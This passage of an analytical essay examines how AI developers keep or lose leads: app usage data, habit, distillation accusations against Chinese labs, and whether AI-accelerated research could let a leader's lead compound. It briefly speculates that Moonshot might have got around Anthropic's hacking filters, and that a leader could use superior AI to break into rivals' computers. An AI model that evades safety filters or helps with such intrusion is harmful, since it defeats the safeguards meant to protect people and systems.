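Default placement has a mixed record in AI. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta AI passed Gemini to become the second most-used chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7 percent of daily users to Gemini's 17.2. Meta can promote its assistant in social apps that people already use. But Meta AI's users spend far less time in it than users of the other apps do, which suggests that placement is better at getting people to open an assistant than to rely on it. Microsoft's Copilot did worse, losing 84 percent of its daily app users in the United States between March and July 2026, before Microsoft merged the app with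 its Copilot app for businesses. These figures cover only the phone app and exclude people who use Copilot inside Windows or Office, where its placement is strongest.

Habit seems to explain more of ChatGPT's staying power. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini and 6 percent Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Someone who has tried only one assistant and found that it works has little reason to look for another, as economists argued in the 1980s about pioneering brands. But people can form habits around a rival too. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that in November 2025 people with the ChatGPT app spent 17 minutes a day in it and people with the Gemini app about 11. The growth rates it gives imply that the figures eight months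 earlier were about 16 and 5 minutes.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that companies often set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. This protects whichever developer's model a company used when it built its system, and in coding that developer was often Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

Network effects, which helped social media companies keep their users, are weak for chatbots. A person gets much the same answer whether a million or a billion other people use the chatbot.

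### Imitation and distillation

A follower can learn from a leader without copying anything. Once OpenAI showed that models do better on hard problems when they reason at length, other laboratories knew the approach was worth funding. This is the free-riding described in the 1988 theory, and it is easy in AI because a product launch reveals so much about what works.

Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories also gain from building openly on one another's innovations. He says engineers in Silicon Valley pass technical secrets to friends after work. In February, he wrote that the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months, though many people would have expected it to grow because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had far more resources.

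Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets a follower copy some of a leader's capabilities as well as its ideas. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

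Lambert's view falls between the two. He thinks distillation likely accounts for much of open models' catching up, but matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts rather than from a stronger model's answers.

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle this from outside. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used it only late in training, when most of the work on such a large model was presumably finished. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

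The Decoder finds some support for the accusation in K3's weak hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. But a few months later, Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Either Moonshot found another way to teach those skills or it got around the filters, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

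Although customers and attackers have no reason to care where a model's ability came from, forecasters do, because a follower that depends on the leader's outputs can't start until the leader releases something. Suppose a leader finishes a model on January 1 and releases it on April 1, and a follower needs three months to collect the model's answers, train on them and release its own model. The follower matches the leader on July 1, six months after the leader's model was ready. If the leader holds its next model for six months instead of three, the follower ends up nine months behind even though it worked just as fast. The longer hold would not delay a follower that had developed its own methods.

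Distillation from a single leader can bring a follower close to that leader in the subjects it copies, but to pass the leader it needs something more, such as its own reinforcement learning or distillation from several leaders with different strengths.

Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models, announced on November 30, may provide a partial test of whether distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. If it is, their progress should slow after a few months without new Anthropic models to copy. The test won't be clean, because OpenAI and Google are still releasing models and export controls could also slow Chinese developers.

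### Could a short lead compound?

All of this evidence comes from products, such as copying machines and light beer, that don't help to build their own successors. AI models do, so the developer that first has a model really useful for AI research might improve faster than its rivals, build an even better model, and gain a growing lead that they never close. If that happened, the evidence from earlier products would be a poor guide to AI.

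The best evidence that AI can help a leading developer improve its models faster is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But faster progress doesn't automatically lengthen the developer's lead, measured in time.

Suppose a follower is six months behind, and any developer's progress doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. After reaching that level, the leader improves at double speed for six months before the follower gets there. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old speed, so the gap in capability doubles. The follower then speeds up too, and is still six months behind because it is following the same path six months later.

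The same holds for any acceleration that depends only on how good a developer's own models are. The gap in capability grows, but the lag in months stays the same. If progress became fast enough, even a six-month lag might leave a developer facing a rival whose systems could outdo it at everything. The leader might then use those systems to make its lead permanent, for example by taking over markets or breaking into the follower's computers.

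The lag will grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level. One such advantage could be chips, since a leader with more revenue can buy more of them, and AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test ideas. Another could be secrecy, but only until a model is released. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that speed up research, so rivals can then get much of the same help. If the leader's unreleased model makes research 20 percent faster than the best public one does, the leader gains a little over a week by holding it for six weeks and about five weeks by holding it for six months. Longer delays before release would therefore make the lead more likely to compound, even if the developer delays for safety reasons.

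Imitation, by contrast, helps followers catch up, since a follower that can see which methods worked can avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. So far the two effects seem roughly balanced. China's lag on Epoch AI's index was slightly shorter at a score of 155 than at 150. Among American companies, OpenAI had a model within about three points of Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index eight days after Fable's release. But most of these comparisons come from before or just after the acceleration that METR measured, so leads could still last longer in 2027.

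The lag in months is a better sign of whether a lead is compounding than the gap in points. If everyone's progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed the same, the gap in points would double, and journalists would probably report that the leader was pulling away.
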